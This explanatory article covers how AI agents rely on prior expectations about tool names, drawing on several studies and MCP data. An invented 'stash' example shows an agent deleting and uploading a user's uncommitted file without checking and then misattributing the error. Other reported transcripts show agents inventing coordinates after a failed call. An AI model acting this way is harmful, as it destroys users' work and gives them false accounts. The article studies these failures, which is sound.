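# How AI agents treat unfamiliar tools, commands and permissions as if they were familiar ones

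## How an agent decides what a tool does

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps: it calls a tool, reads the result, and chooses its next call. A tool is anything the agent can call to fetch information or change something, such as a function, a web service's API, a shell command or a button on a screen. Models learn a lot about common tools in training because their training text includes many examples of code, manuals and recorded terminal sessions. But they also encounter tools that this text didn't cover, such as a company's internal commands, a service that launched last month, or an old command whose behavior has changed since training. An agent tends to treat an unfamiliar tool like the most similar one it knows. This usually works, but when it doesn't, the agent may write code that fails, delete files it meant to keep, or use a key that grants more access than it assumed.

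### The loop, and the part of a tool the model never sees

The software around the model, known as the harness, runs the tools for it. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, the model "never receives your implementation", only the tool's definition and the returned result.

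Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, write a tool as a set of four things,

$$t_i = \{n_i, d_i, p_i, e_i\}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the code that runs, while $n_i$, $d_i$ and $p_i$ stand for the tool's name, description and parameters. Given a request $q$ and $k$ tools, a model $M$ produces a piece of text $s$ by sampling:

$$s \sim P_M(s \mid q, (n_1, d_1, p_1), \ldots, (n_k, d_k, p_k)).$$

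Suppose $s$ contains a call $c$ to tool $i$. The harness runs $e_i$ on the call's arguments and obtains a result $r$, and the model continues with $c$ and $r$ added to what it conditions on. The code $e_i$ never appears to the right of the bar. It affects what the model conditions on only through $r$, which contains only what the tool's author chose to return for one set of arguments on one occasion. A command that copies a file and a command that copies it and also emails it to a stranger can both return "done". Training enters through the subscript $M$, so two models given identical tool lists can predict different behavior from the same tool.

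Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets one application use tools from servers run by many independent suppliers. The specification requires each tool to have a name and a parameter schema (a machine-readable list of the parameters and their types), but the description is optional. Names need to be unique only within one server, so an agent connected to two servers may find two tools named `search` unless the application adds a prefix to tell them apart.

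### Four ways to find out

An agent can learn what a tool does from its prior expectation, the tool description, the source code or manual, and the results it observes. The prior expectation comes from similar tools in the model's training data. The agent has it before reading anything about the tool, and the other sources can then confirm or correct it.

An agent can look to a tool's description to learn what the tool does, but the protocol has no mechanism for comparing the description with the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, using a language model to make that comparison. They found that 11.3% of the tools had no description. The model flagged mismatches in 1,907 (11.2%) of the 17,030 tools that had one, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. The team checked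 400 of the verdicts by hand, half of them flagged and half cleared, and found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true share of mismatches is a little higher, perhaps 13%. Some of the mismatches would be hard to guess. One tool is described as a converter for local PDF files, but its code uploads the file to an outside service. Another is described as requiring the user's approval before each order goes to an exchange, but its code submits the order directly.

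MCP also lets a server attach hints to a tool, for example that it only reads data or that it may destroy some. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The default is to treat a tool without hints as potentially destructive, though some applications follow it more strictly than others.

An agent can learn more about a tool from its source code than from a description, if it can get the code. This is consistent with the formal picture above, because an agent with a shell can open a script using another tool and receive the code as an ordinary result. For a remote service, there is usually only the manual. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a study of agents working in business software, compared runs with and without the official product documentation. When the pages suited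 the task, agents quickly found details that they could not have discovered by exploring the system, but otherwise they adopted needlessly complicated strategies and spent much of their allowance of tool calls on reading. Agents also do not always consult documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) counts at least one use of it in 238 of 380 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code and in 16 of 43 with another, Codex. The researchers did not observe agents checking the outcome against what they had read, as human developers often do.

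The results of a call are the most direct evidence of what a tool does, and the agent sees them only after the call has run. The MCP specification recommends passing errors from tool calls to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again, but a call that succeeds at the wrong thing returns no error to prompt a correction.

### Why guessing pays

Relying on prior expectation requires no extra calls or reading. The alternatives can require a lot of reading. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, another page of the company's documentation, the tool definitions in a typical five-server setup take up about 55,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads) before any work begins, and models choose tools markedly less well once the list passes 30 to 50 tools.

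The guess is also usually right, because programmers follow conventions and copy one another. Some evidence comes from the tools Anthropic uses in training. It publishes definitions of tools for common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, and reports that Claude calls them more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. Much of the benefit comes from the tools' names. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 58.1% to 31.9% when researchers replaced tool names with meaningless ones.

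A familiar name predicts a tool's purpose much better than it predicts the tool's details. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined the definitions of 367,174 MCP tools in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* and found that the 169 tools named `send_email` had 78 different sets of parameters. They also offered five models a choice between two email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field. When one tool used `to` and the other used `recipient_id`, the models picked the `recipient_id` tool in 1% to 10% of trials. When `receiver` replaced `recipient_id`, the models picked the `receiver` tool in 35% to 51%. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests an internal account number, while the requests gave email addresses. Both tools could have served the request, so the models were relying on what the field name generally means in software.

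Checking what a tool does before using it is worthwhile when $pL > c$, where $p$ is the chance that the agent's expectation is wrong, $L$ is the time lost if it is, and $c$ is the time taken by a check that would reveal the error. Suppose $p$ is 1 in 100 and a check takes one call of ten seconds. If a wrong guess about a search tool wastes one call, the expected loss is a hundredth of a call, so checking is a waste of time. If a wrong guess about a deletion tool destroys eight hours of work, the expected loss is about 29 calls, so checking is worthwhile. An agent that guesses equally readily in both cases saves very little time with the search tool and risks losing hours of work with the deletion tool.

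### Three ways a tool can change

An agent's expectations of a tool go wrong in different ways depending on what has changed. The categories below come from the OpenAgent study by Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), who trained agents on a set of map and ticket-price tools and then altered the tools.

- A new name for the same behaviour: `search_map_coordinates` becomes `lookup_location_latlong` and still returns a place's coordinates.
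- A familiar name with new behaviour: a ticket-price tool that used to halve the full price now returns a tenth of it.
- A new order of dependence among tools: a phone number used to lead to a place's name, and now the name leads to the phone number.

A renamed tool usually causes visible problems, because the agent overlooks it or calls the old name and gets an error. A change in the order of calls tends to show up partway through a plan, when the agent needs an input it does not yet have, although it may invent one. When the name stays the same but the behaviour changes, the call can go through without an error and return a plausible but wrong price.

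### An invented example: "stash"

In an invented example, a company gives its staff and agents a command named `stash`, which uploads a file to the team's archive and then deletes the local copy. An analyst asks an agent to find out why a pricing script, `forecast.py`, gives wrong totals. The analyst has been editing the script for two days and has not committed the edits (saved them to the project's history) in Git, a version-control program.

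The agent's training data included many examples of `git stash`. According to the Git manual, that command saves local modifications and returns the working directory to the last commit, and `git stash apply` restores the modifications. The agent's tool list now includes a tool named `stash`, with the description "Stash a file for the team", a required parameter `path` and an optional parameter `retention_days`.

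1. The agent wants to know whether the recent edits caused the fault. It plans to set them aside, run the last committed version, and then restore them. The plan is sound.
2. It sees `stash` and takes it for the company's wrapper around `git stash`. Two details fit badly. `git stash` works without any arguments, and a retention period makes little sense for edits that the agent means to bring back in five minutes. Noticing this would have cost no call at all.
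3. The agent could still open the script behind the command, where the upload and the deletion stand a few lines apart. It could also run the command on an empty scratch file and see whether the file is still there. It does neither, and calls `stash` on `forecast.py`.
4. The tool returns "1 file stashed". A wrapper around `git stash` might have returned exactly the same words, so the message gives the agent no reason to think again.
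5. The agent tries to run the script and gets an error, because the file does not exist. After a real `git stash` the last committed version would be sitting there. This is the first result that contradicts the expectation, and stopping to ask why would expose the mistake. The agent instead assumes that the file went missing for some other reason, fetches the committed version from Git, gets correct totals and concludes that the edits were at fault.
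6. It runs `git stash apply` to restore the edits. Git has nothing to restore.

The checks in steps 2 and 3 could have prevented the upload, while a check at step 5 could only have shortened the search for the file. Asking the analyst for permission might not have helped, since a person who sees a request to run `stash forecast.py` can easily make the same guess as the agent. Model Context Protocol noted that, as of March 2026, no application showed a tool's hints in its approval prompts.

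### What each case has to show

Four questions apply to every case that follows: what the agent expected, what the tool did, what the agent could have checked with the access it had at the time, and what harm the mistake caused. The third needs care because almost any error looks avoidable to someone who already knows which line of the manual mattered. For the fourth, the harm can extend beyond the original task. In the invented case, the analyst can download the edits from the archive and lose perhaps an hour. But if the script contains confidential prices and the whole team can read the archive, the disclosure is the greater harm, and downloading the edits does not undo it.

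A bad outcome with an unfamiliar tool can have causes other than a mistaken expectation. The agent may have known too little to expect anything, as when someone types a command with a meaningless name to see what happens. The harness or the server may have been at fault. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 19 reported issues in which tools did not reach the application in usable form, 16 of them due to errors in how the server declared the tool. If the company's server had attached the archive code to an accurate description of `git stash`, even an agent that read everything carefully would have lost the file. And if a credential, the key or access token that lets its holder use a service, permits too much, a small mistake can become a large loss, whatever caused the mistake.

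The final outcome seldom shows which of these causes was responsible. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) makes the related point that the success rate on a task cannot show whether an agent never investigated a tool, investigated and found nothing usable, or had the evidence and failed to apply it. Better evidence comes from any assumption the agent stated before the call, and from the commands around the call. In the invented case, the agent would have run `git stash apply` only if it believed it had used `git stash`. An experimenter can also change only the tool's name and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Incident reports rarely allow that test, so conclusions drawn from them have to rest on the agent's words and commands.

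## Familiar names with new meanings

An experimenter can test whether a model relies on a name or a definition by keeping the name and changing the definition. If the model has the new definition in its prompt and still acts on the old one, it is probably following the name. Researchers have run such tests on Python functions, a purpose-built set of map tools, and real updates to software libraries. In most of these tests the model writes code instead of calling tools, but it still has to use a name it knows from training whose meaning has changed.

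### Swapping `len` and `print`

In Python, `len` returns the length of a list or a piece of text, and `print` displays a value on the screen. The language lets a programmer reassign even these built-in names. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, gave language models programs that begin by exchanging two of them:

```python
len, print = print, len
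def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The text in quotation marks is a docstring, a note on what the function should do. The body of the function is missing, and there are two candidates for it:

```python
    len(print(x))    # correct after the swap
    print(len(x))    # correct in ordinary Python
```

After the swap, `print(x)` returns the length of `x` and `len(x)` displays `x`, so the first candidate does what the docstring asks. The second candidate, which would be right in almost any other program, displays `x` and then crashes.

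The team made 1,000 such problems from real functions in 559 GitHub repositories. For each function, they picked two built-in functions that it used and put the swap at the top. The correct answer was then the original body with the two names exchanged, and the unchanged body was wrong.

The models did not have to write anything. The team computed the probability that a model assigned to each body as a continuation of the prompt, and took the more probable body as the model's choice. If $q$ is the prompt, $b^{+}$ the correct body and $b^{-}$ the wrong one, the loss on a problem is

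$$-\log \frac{P_M(b^{+} \mid q)}{P_M(b^{+} \mid q) + P_M(b^{-} \mid q)}.$$

A model with no preference has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss is higher the more strongly a model prefers the wrong body.

Every model had zero accuracy, regardless of size. Size affected only how strongly the models preferred the wrong body, and only in some families. Among general text models, larger versions of Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3 preferred it more strongly, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 between the logarithms of size and loss. Among models trained on code, Salesforce's CodeGen showed little trend, and OpenAI's Codex improved with size, but there were only two Codex models to compare.

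Chat models did not report probabilities, so the team showed them both programs and asked which was correct. Anthropic's two Claude models of the time scored between 10% and 18%, with the larger one scoring higher, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored under 4%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the models were not choosing at random. They usually picked the normal-looking program, even though the line that made it wrong was at the top of the prompt.

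One objection to the probability test is that programs that swap `len` and `print` are very rare, so a model trained to predict text has had almost no chance to learn what follows such a line. The model may also have seen some of the original functions on GitHub. The objection applies less to the chat test, because the task there was to give the correct program rather than the likely one.

### Teaching a model a tool and then changing it

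Nobody outside the companies that train these models knows exactly what the models learned about `len`. In the OpenAgent study, Lv and colleagues avoided this problem by training the expectation into a model themselves. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it to answer questions about places in Beijing with 12 tools. Typically, the agent is given a phone number and has to find the location. It calls `caller_id_lookup` to get the place's name, then `search_map_coordinates` to get its coordinates. The team replaced the names and phone numbers in the database with random strings so the agent could not answer from memory. They used 6,050 questions for training and 880 for testing.

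One copy of the model learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked examples. All the examples showed successful tool calls. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions itself and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The reward was 0.8 for a correct answer plus 0.2 for correct formatting. With unaltered tools, the supervised copy answered about 82% of the test questions correctly and the reinforcement copy about 91%, compared with 29% for the model before either kind of training.

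The team then changed the tools one at a time and updated their descriptions to match. Neither copy had been trained on any of these changes. The table gives accuracy in percent when the changed tool was `get_adult_cost_by_name`, which returns a discounted ticket price.

| Alteration to the adult-price tool | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
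| Synonym: `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` | 30.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| Small change: `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` | 29.2 | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| Random name: `Tool_r6t7` | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Old name kept, description rules out its old use | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Discount factor changed from 0.5 to 0.1 | 28.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 |

These are shares of all 880 questions, many of which never need the adult-price tool, so the failure rate on the questions that do need it must be higher than the table shows.

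Replacing the tool's name with a synonym did little harm to either copy. The supervised copy's rate of invalid calls was 5% with the synonym, a complete rewording, but 17% with `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, which is almost the old name. This is probably because a model writes a name piece by piece, and once it has started a familiar name, it tends to finish it the usual way. In one transcript, the tool was named `search_for_map_coordinates`, but the supervised agent called `search_map_coordinates`. After getting an error that no such tool was registered, it made up coordinates for the place and passed them to the distance tool.

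Random names lowered scores more, because the agent could recognise the tool only by its description. When the team gave the distance and coordinate tools random names instead, the supervised copy scored 60% and 68%, and the reinforcement copy scored 88% and 91%.

#### A familiar name that the description rules out

The largest losses in the table come from a trap in which a familiar tool name was given a new function. The list still contained `get_adult_cost_by_name`, but according to its new description, it calculated only service fees, not ticket prices. A tool with a new name, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, did the old job. The two descriptions contained all the information an agent needed, and it could read them without making a tool call.

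In the synonym test, the same new name appeared without the old one beside it. The supervised copy scored 78.5% on that test and 40.8% when the old name was still on the list. So the old name's presence accounted for about 38 of the 41 points the copy lost, and the difficulty of recognising the new name for only about 4. For the reinforcement copy, the old name accounted for 23 of the 27 points lost.

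The rate of calls to the ruled-out tool followed a similar pattern. It was 1.6% before training, 23.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.8% after reinforcement learning. The original model had no particular tendency to call `get_adult_cost_by_name`, and training created one. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that a prior expectation can cause the mistake.

Avoiding the old tool did not always prevent a drop in score. In the version of the trap built around `search_map_coordinates`, the reinforcement copy almost never called the ruled-out old tool (0.14%), yet it scored 73.5%, compared with 91.7% when the old name was absent. It also made fewer calls per question than usual. It may have identified the old tool as unsuitable but stopped before finding the replacement.

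An agent can read a tool's new description and still use the tool as if it hadn't changed, as a transcript from the distance version of the trap shows. The description of `calculate_distance_by_coords` said that the tool now returned a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing the connection. The agent wrote that it would use this fixed distance for connectivity testing, called the tool, received 300.0, and then gave 300.0 as the distance between two places in Beijing.

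Lv and colleagues write that robustness declines as training continues. In the trap built around the adult-price tool, this is true of reinforcement learning, where the gap between normal accuracy and accuracy in the trap grew from 10 points after 40 steps to 27 after 280. In the copy trained by supervised learning, the gap was already 44 points after 200 steps and was 41 after 800, so nearly all the decline in robustness came in the first 200 steps.

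#### A changed rule

The last row of the table shows the effect of changing the discount, when only a number in the tool's description differs from training. The questions ask for the full ticket price, but the tool returns the discounted price, so the agent has to divide by the discount factor.

The copy trained with reinforcement learning lost no accuracy, while the copy trained with supervised learning fell from 82.3% to 68.9%, which is 118 more wrong answers out of 880. In one published error, the agent wrote the new rule in its reasoning but calculated with an old one. The tool returned 18.8, and the agent correctly wrote that it should now divide by 0.1, but it gave the result as 94 instead of 188. Lv and colleagues present this as a return to the old factor of 0.5, but dividing by 0.5 gives 37.6. Dividing by 0.2, the factor for child tickets in training, gives 94.

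#### What the agents did with error messages

The copies could detect some changes only after calling a tool. When the tool returned an error that named its replacement, the reinforcement copy switched to the replacement and stayed 89% to 90% accurate, depending on the tool. The supervised copy scored between 49% and 65%, often because it continued as though the first call had worked. Both copies had more difficulty when the tool returned an empty result with no explanation, and the reinforcement copy's accuracy fell to between 50% and 69%.

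Both copies also did badly when the team reversed the order in which the tools depended on each other, with the supervised copy scoring 40% and the reinforcement copy 44%. Reinforcement learning evidently made the model pay more attention to individual descriptions than supervised fine-tuning did, but it did not teach the model to abandon a familiar plan.

Lv and colleagues suggest that a model trained on successful examples never has to read a tool's output, while a model trained by reinforcement learning loses reward when it ignores an error. This is plausible, but the experiment does not separate it from other causes. The supervised training also ran for more steps and used a learning rate 30 times as high, so the supervised copy may have moved further from the original model, which seldom called the ruled-out tools. The team saw the same trends when they replaced the distance tool with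 a live driving-distance service and retrained both copies. They also tried a remedy called perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, which mixes altered tools and failed calls into the supervised examples.

### Real updates to Python libraries

Libraries often change their functions, and a model that learned the old version will keep writing it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 updates from the release notes of Python libraries such as NumPy, pandas and SciPy. All came from versions released after December 2023, later than the training data of the 11 models in the study. Of these updates, 45 deprecated or removed a function and had a recommended replacement for it, 128 changed a function's name, parameters or return type, and 97 introduced a new function.

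The team asked each model for a short program that used the updated function. In one condition, the prompt contained only a note about the change, such as that SciPy had dropped its `histogram` function and programmers should use NumPy's instead. In the other, the prompt also included the function's documentation, with its parameters and usage notes.

Scoring took two steps. A language model, GPT-5 mini, first judged whether the program made any attempt to adopt the update. Its judgments matched human ones on 91.4% of 1,000 samples. The team then ran the programs that passed, using the exact library version that introduced the change.

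With the note alone, 74.64% of the programs adopted the update and 42.55% of those ran, so about a third of all programs both adopted the update and ran. With the documentation, 92.87% adopted it and 66.36% of those ran, or about three fifths of all programs. GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the 11 models, had 153 successes out of 270 with the note alone and 195 with the documentation.

Changed functions were harder than new ones. With full documentation, 58% of the programs that adopted the update ran when an existing function had changed, compared with 64% when the function was new and 77% when the model had to move to a replacement. This would be expected if old knowledge interferes, since a changed function usually keeps its name and differs in a single parameter. However, the three groups contain different functions and may differ in difficulty for other reasons, which weakens this evidence.

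Documentation sometimes lowered the share of working programs. Given the note alone, the 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, wrote 105 programs that adopted the changed functions, and 44 of them worked. With the documentation, it wrote 119, and 17 worked. GPT-4o mini dropped from 94 working programs out of 121 to 87 out of 124. The study does not explain these declines.

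#### Asking the model to check its own code

Ashik and colleagues also asked the model to reason through the update before writing, which raised the share of adopting programs that ran from 66% to about 68%. Adding self-reflection, where the model reviews its finished program and rewrites it if necessary, raised the share to about 74%. The 11.33% improvement they report for the two additions together is relative, and equals about 7.5 percentage points. Nearly all the gain was in changed functions and new ones, which improved by 10 and 11 points.

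The review was a short checklist. For deprecated functions, the model had to confirm that the old function did not appear, that the replacement had all its required parameters, that there were no invented arguments, and that the program was valid Python. The checklist is sensible and easy to run, but it also shows the model that something has changed and where to look, which an agent working from memory would not know.

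#### What went wrong in the programs that failed

Ashik and colleagues sorted the failures that remained even with documentation, reasoning and self-reflection. Of 2,970 programs, 1,994 succeeded, 195 never adopted the update and 781 adopted it but did not run. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to assign the causes, and its labels matched theirs in 45 of 50 cases they labelled by hand.

Among the 195, the model left out the update in 82, used only the old function in 32, and mixed old and new in 24. Most of the rest involved invented functions, which were the usual failure when the function was new. One omission involved `unique_values`, a function that NumPy added in June 2024. Although the prompt included its documentation, GPT-4o mini called the older function `unique` and used `unique_values` as the name of the variable that held the result. The program ran and gave the right output for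 the plain list of numbers in the example, so the only problem was that the model hadn't done what the prompt asked.

Among the 781 programs that did not run, 26.6% had wrong parameters and 16% relied on behaviour the function did not have, such as a method missing from its result. Another 47.9% had syntax errors or other mistakes unrelated to the update.

These counts put a rough limit on how much of the trouble old habits can explain. Outdated code is plainly visible in 56 programs, under 2% of the total. Even if every omission and wrong parameter also came from old habits, which is unlikely, the share would be about 12%. The headline figure of 66.36% therefore reflects how well small models write Python more than how much they rely on old functions. The study did not give the same models documentation for unchanged functions, a comparison that could have separated the two.

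### Which part of the documentation helps

*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of the documentation help models use new and changed Python functions by supplying the parts separately. It kept only tasks that a model failed in all three attempts without documentation and that a stronger model could solve with it. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model specialised in code, this left 1,670 tasks on 856 functions from 20 libraries. A program passed only if it ran and called the function in the same way as a reference solution.

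| Information supplied | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Prose description of the function's behaviour | 3.2 |
| Name and parameters | 43.0 |
| Source code | 50.0 |
| Usage examples | 67.2 |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5 |
| All of the above | 71.4 |

The first row understates how useful prose descriptions are. If a description doesn't name the function, the model has to guess the name, and a wrong guess is scored as a failure. The comparison between the second and fifth rows matters more for agents, because a tool list always contains names and parameters. Adding examples raised the score from 43.0% to 69.5%. The other five models in the study, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, also scored 18 to 25 points higher with examples than with names and parameters on a common set of tasks.

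Examples were nearly enough, except for familiar functions that had changed. Adding the name and parameters to the examples made almost no difference for new functions (68.5% against 69.1%), but it raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions whose parameters had changed. A full list of parameters shows that a parameter from the older version has been removed, which a single example of a correct call does not. Liu and colleagues recommend that documentation also point out what has changed.

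A language model wrote the usage examples from the official documentation, and the benchmark also drew on that documentation, which may have made the examples seem more useful than they were. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with new examples, the scores were lower, but examples were still the most useful part.

In these tests the researchers gave the model the right pages, but an agent usually has to find them. When a search tool supplied the five best matches from a collection covering many functions, the score with all the information fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Even on 960 tasks where the search had found the right function, the model scored 6.4 points lower than with the complete pages alone.

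### Outdated knowledge and ignored instructions

A model may use an old function because it has no information about the new one, or it may use the old function even when the new definition is in its prompt. The first problem calls for documentation, but adding more will do little for the second.

In NovelAPIBench, missing information was the larger problem. On 348 tasks that Liu and colleagues set aside for a further experiment, the small Qwen model solved 0.3% without documentation and 71.3% with it. A stronger model had solved all of these tasks with the same documentation, so the small model's remaining failures came from how it used the documentation. In 6.9% of the tasks, it wrote its own version of the function instead of calling the documented one. Fine-tuning on other functions cut this to 0.3% and raised the success rate to 82.8%, or 85.3% with a method that trains a model to work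 from retrieved documents. The fine-tuned models still solved under 3% of the tasks without documentation, which shows that they had become better at using it but had learned almost nothing about the new functions.

This also qualifies the OpenAgent result. Supervised fine-tuning made Lv and colleagues' agent less attentive to tool descriptions, but it made Liu and colleagues' model better at using them. The effect presumably depends on whether a model has to read the descriptions to do well on the training examples. In the OpenAgent training set the tools never changed, so an agent could do well by memorising their names.

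The OpenAgent trap and the changed discount are the clearest tests of whether models ignore text, because the correct definition was in the prompt throughout. The Python swap is nearly as clear, although the model had to work out the consequences of the first line. Ashik and colleagues' study involves both missing information and ignored text. Adding documentation improved the results, which shows that information had been missing, but some programs still used the old function afterwards, which shows that some models did not follow the text.

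### Whether current models do the same

The main objection to this evidence is that the models are small or old. The OpenAgent model has 7 billion parameters, Ashik and colleagues chose models whose training data ended before December 2023, and the largest model in NovelAPIBench has 32 billion parameters. The chat models in the Python test date from early 2023. Today's leading models are far better at code and routinely reason at length before answering, so they would probably handle a one-line swap of `len` and `print` correctly. No one seems to have published a rerun of that test on the leading models of 2026.

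*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published at a machine-learning conference in 2026, comes closest to testing how agents handle familiar names with new meanings. The researchers gave 11 models, which they call frontier models, the formal rules of a small C-like programming language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. In one version of the rules, familiar symbols swap meanings, so that `+` subtracts and `-` adds. Accuracy reached 90% with the normal meanings, but fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules changed and the programs became more complex. The changed symbols can't account for the whole fall, because long and deeply nested programs are hard to trace under any rules.

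A follow-up by Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, used a much simpler task. Models had to predict only whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it broke. Swapping the meanings of `*` and `/` can still change the correct answer, because `x / 0` becomes a harmless multiplication and `x * 0` becomes an illegal division by zero. The study's open coding models did especially poorly under the changed rules.

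Both studies include a version that replaces the familiar symbols with unfamiliar ones, which have no old meaning to fall back on. Marinov and colleagues report poor results on this version too, so some of the difficulty comes from applying strange rules of any kind. Only the additional difficulty with familiar symbols can be due to their old meanings. Based on the two studies, the effect probably outlasted the models of 2023, but neither study shows how large it is in the best models of late 2026.

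These tests also differ from the way agents work, because Ashik and colleagues' models never saw their programs run. A coding agent normally runs its program, reads the error and tries again, so many of the 781 crashes would have delayed it by a minute or two. Running the program doesn't help when the old meaning causes no error. Ashik and colleagues counted a program as correct if it adopted the update and ran, so they would have missed an update that only changed a program's output. The agent that reported a ticket price of 94 instead of 188 also got no error message, but it could have caught the mistake by redoing the division.

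## Tools whose names say nothing

A familiar name usually helps an agent, though it sometimes misleads it. One way to measure how much names help is to remove them. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a simulated server whose commands had random names and no documentation, so the models had to learn what each command did by trial and error.

### Twenty-eight commands without labels

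The server has 28 tools for ordinary administration work, such as `read_file`, `network_ping` and `decode_base64`. At the start of each episode, the benchmark hides almost everything that would identify them:

- Each tool gets a random name, such as `fn_3d8a`.
- The tool list shows no parameters. An agent that calls a tool with the wrong ones gets an error listing the right ones, but only as `arg_0`, `arg_1` and so on, with their types.
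- Codes such as `out_c2b` replace the labels in a tool's output. Each tool has its own codes.
- Two random strings replace the words for success and failure.

Three commands keep their plain names, so the agent can always submit an answer, skip a task or end the episode. Each episode consists of five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions for each. The agent keeps the full history, so it can use what it learns in one task in later ones. Each task needs four tools and a submission, so an episode takes at least 25 actions. Toh and colleagues ran 20 episodes per model in each condition and counted an episode as complete if the model solved all five tasks.

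In their illustration of an episode, the agent first has to find a passcode:

1. It supposes that `fn_d588` reads files, calls it and gets an error.
2. It gives up that guess and tries `fn_32e7`, which returns a clue that the passcode is in an environment variable (a named setting that programs on the server can read).
3. It looks up the variable with `fn_b2b9` and gets the passcode.
4. It submits the passcode, and the benchmark confirms that the task is complete. The second task begins, and the agent tries `fn_614f` in search of the server's network interfaces.

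The agent still relied on its training here. It expected a server to have a command for reading files and only had to find out which one.

Toh and colleagues also tested three further difficulties, separately and together. In the first, seven of the 28 tools swap names between tasks. In the second, 15% of valid calls return a timeout. In the third, some tasks have a command that starts a countdown, and the server resets unless the agent finishes within ten actions. The table shows the percentage of episodes that each of six models completed, and the average for all 15 models.

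| Model | Normal names | Scrambled | Scrambled, names shift | Scrambled, calls fail | Scrambled, countdown | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95 | 55 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
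| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average of 15 | 93 | 32 | 23 | 26 | 19 | 3 |

The average score with scrambled names was 32%, but no model scored near it. Three models completed every episode, three completed between 45% and 60%, and the other nine completed 10% or less.

In 85% to 100% of their failures under scrambled conditions, those nine models ended the episode themselves instead of running out of actions. Their scores therefore reflect how soon they quit as well as how well they can work out what a tool does. GPT-5.4 might have done much better if it had not been able to end the episode, but Toh and colleagues did not test this. The fall from 93% to 32% isn't the effect of tool names alone, because the parameters and output labels disappeared too.

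The models that coped with the missing labels needed more calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 25 actions per completed episode with normal names and 81 with scrambled ones. Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 26 to 116.

Sonnet 5 scored zero in the last column, but it still solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks. Toh and colleagues didn't test the difficulties in pairs, so it is unclear which combination lowered the score. Shifting names and the countdown seem the most likely cause, because finding a tool that has moved can easily take more than ten actions. Timeouts are less likely, because they don't count against the countdown or the 100 actions.

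### Tracing a name that has moved

When names shift, the seven affected tools pass them around in a ring, and an agent with good notes can use this to find a missing tool. A ring of three tools, with invented names, looks like this:

| Name | Tool before the shift | Tool after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| `fn_a` | file reader | decoder |
| `fn_b` | ping | file reader |
| `fn_c` | decoder | ping |

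Suppose the agent needs to read a file.

1. It calls `fn_a`, which used to be the file reader. The response has the decoder's output codes, which stay with a tool when its name changes. So the decoder is now at `fn_a`.
2. According to the agent's notes, the decoder used to be at `fn_c`. A tool has only one name at a time, so `fn_c` must now belong to something else. The agent calls it and gets the ping tool.
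3. The ping tool used to be at `fn_b`. The agent calls `fn_b` and gets the file reader.

Tracing takes two more calls than if nothing had moved. With only three tools this saves nothing, since trying the other two names in random order would take 1.5 extra calls on average. With 28 tools and a ring of seven, tracing takes six extra calls, while a random search takes 14 on average. The agent can trace without knowing that the names form a ring, as long as it sees that when a tool turns up under a new name, its old name must now call a different tool.

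A task that needs four tools will not always need one that has moved. If the agent's notes are complete and up to date, the expected cost of tracing is

$$\left(1 - \frac{\binom{21}{4}}{\binom{28}{4}}\right) \times 6 \approx 4.25$$

extra calls per task. The part in brackets is the probability, about 71%, that at least one of the four tools is among the seven that moved.

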